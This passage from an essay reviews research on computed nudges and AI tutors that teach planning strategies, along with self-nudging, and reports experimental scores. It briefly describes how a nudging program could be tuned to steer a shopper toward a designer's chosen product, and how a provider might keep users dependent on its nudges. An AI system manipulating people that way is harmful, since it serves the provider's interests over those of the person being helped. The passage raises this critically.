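The remaining methods leave the choice with the person and try to help her choose well. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) assume that people use their minds nearly as well as they can. A nudge changes how someone encounters a choice but leaves all the options open. Under this assumption, it works by making some mental steps easier than others, and the designer can compute which ones to make easier.

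In their experiment, 150 people chose among six options, each paying one of three amounts depending on the colour of a ball. People knew how likely each colour was, but many payments were hidden, and revealing one cost up to four points. In each round the researchers could take a total of six points off these prices, either at random or where their model predicted it would help most. People earned 89.66 points a round after costs with the model's discounts, compared with 81.55 with random ones, and they also spent less on revealing payments. *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023) extends the approach to default options, suggested alternatives and highlighted information, and finds that computed nudges improve decisions more than intuitive ones.

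These gains came under favourable conditions. The program knew all the hidden payments when it chose the discounts, and the researchers could tell from people's clicks what they were thinking about, which normally isn't possible. The same method could also serve someone else's goal. Callaway and colleagues show that a designer can choose the discounts to make a person as likely as possible to pick a particular option, for example by discounting the information that shows its advantages. The designer has to write the goal down, so others can inspect it, but a shopper who never sees it can't tell whether a website highlights a product for her benefit.

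Teaching her a strategy gives her more control, since she can use it or ignore it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that tutored people in planning a three-step route. The last step could gain or lose them up to $48, the first only $4, and revealing any amount cost $1. The program computed the best strategy, which is to look at the final destinations first and set off as soon as one shows $48. When people looked in the wrong place, it made them wait and showed them where they should have looked.

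On a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 100 (the best possible score), people who had practised with the tutor scored 94.4 on later rounds without it, while people who had practised alone scored 77.0. Telling people which route they should have taken, without commenting on how they planned, didn't help (73.5). A day later, tutored people still outscored the others on a longer, five-step task, 81.2 to 57.6.

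The benefit shrank when the task looked different. In a simulated road trip, where people searched for hotel prices and the prices in the final cities varied most, the tutored group scored 52.2 and those who had practised alone scored 43.9. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy in an environment where it wasn't especially useful. So the tutor had taught them a new rule of thumb without teaching them when it works, and such a rule can mislead people in a different environment. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

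Nudging has the opposite drawback, because the person depends on it every time. That may suit the company that provides the nudges, since it can still steer her later, when its interests and hers differ. If it taught her to plan, she would no longer need its help. A company might therefore keep nudging even where teaching would serve both of them better today.

Reijula and Hertwig (2020) suggest letting people nudge themselves. Someone who eats too many biscuits can put them on a high shelf, and someone who quits the gym can arrange the deposit herself. A value learner could explain how these arrangements work and let people choose one, which avoids most of the worry about manipulation. This works best for people who already suspect what their problem is. The woman who expects to exercise every week and never does would see no reason to set up a deposit, so the learner might first have to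 show her how often she went last year.
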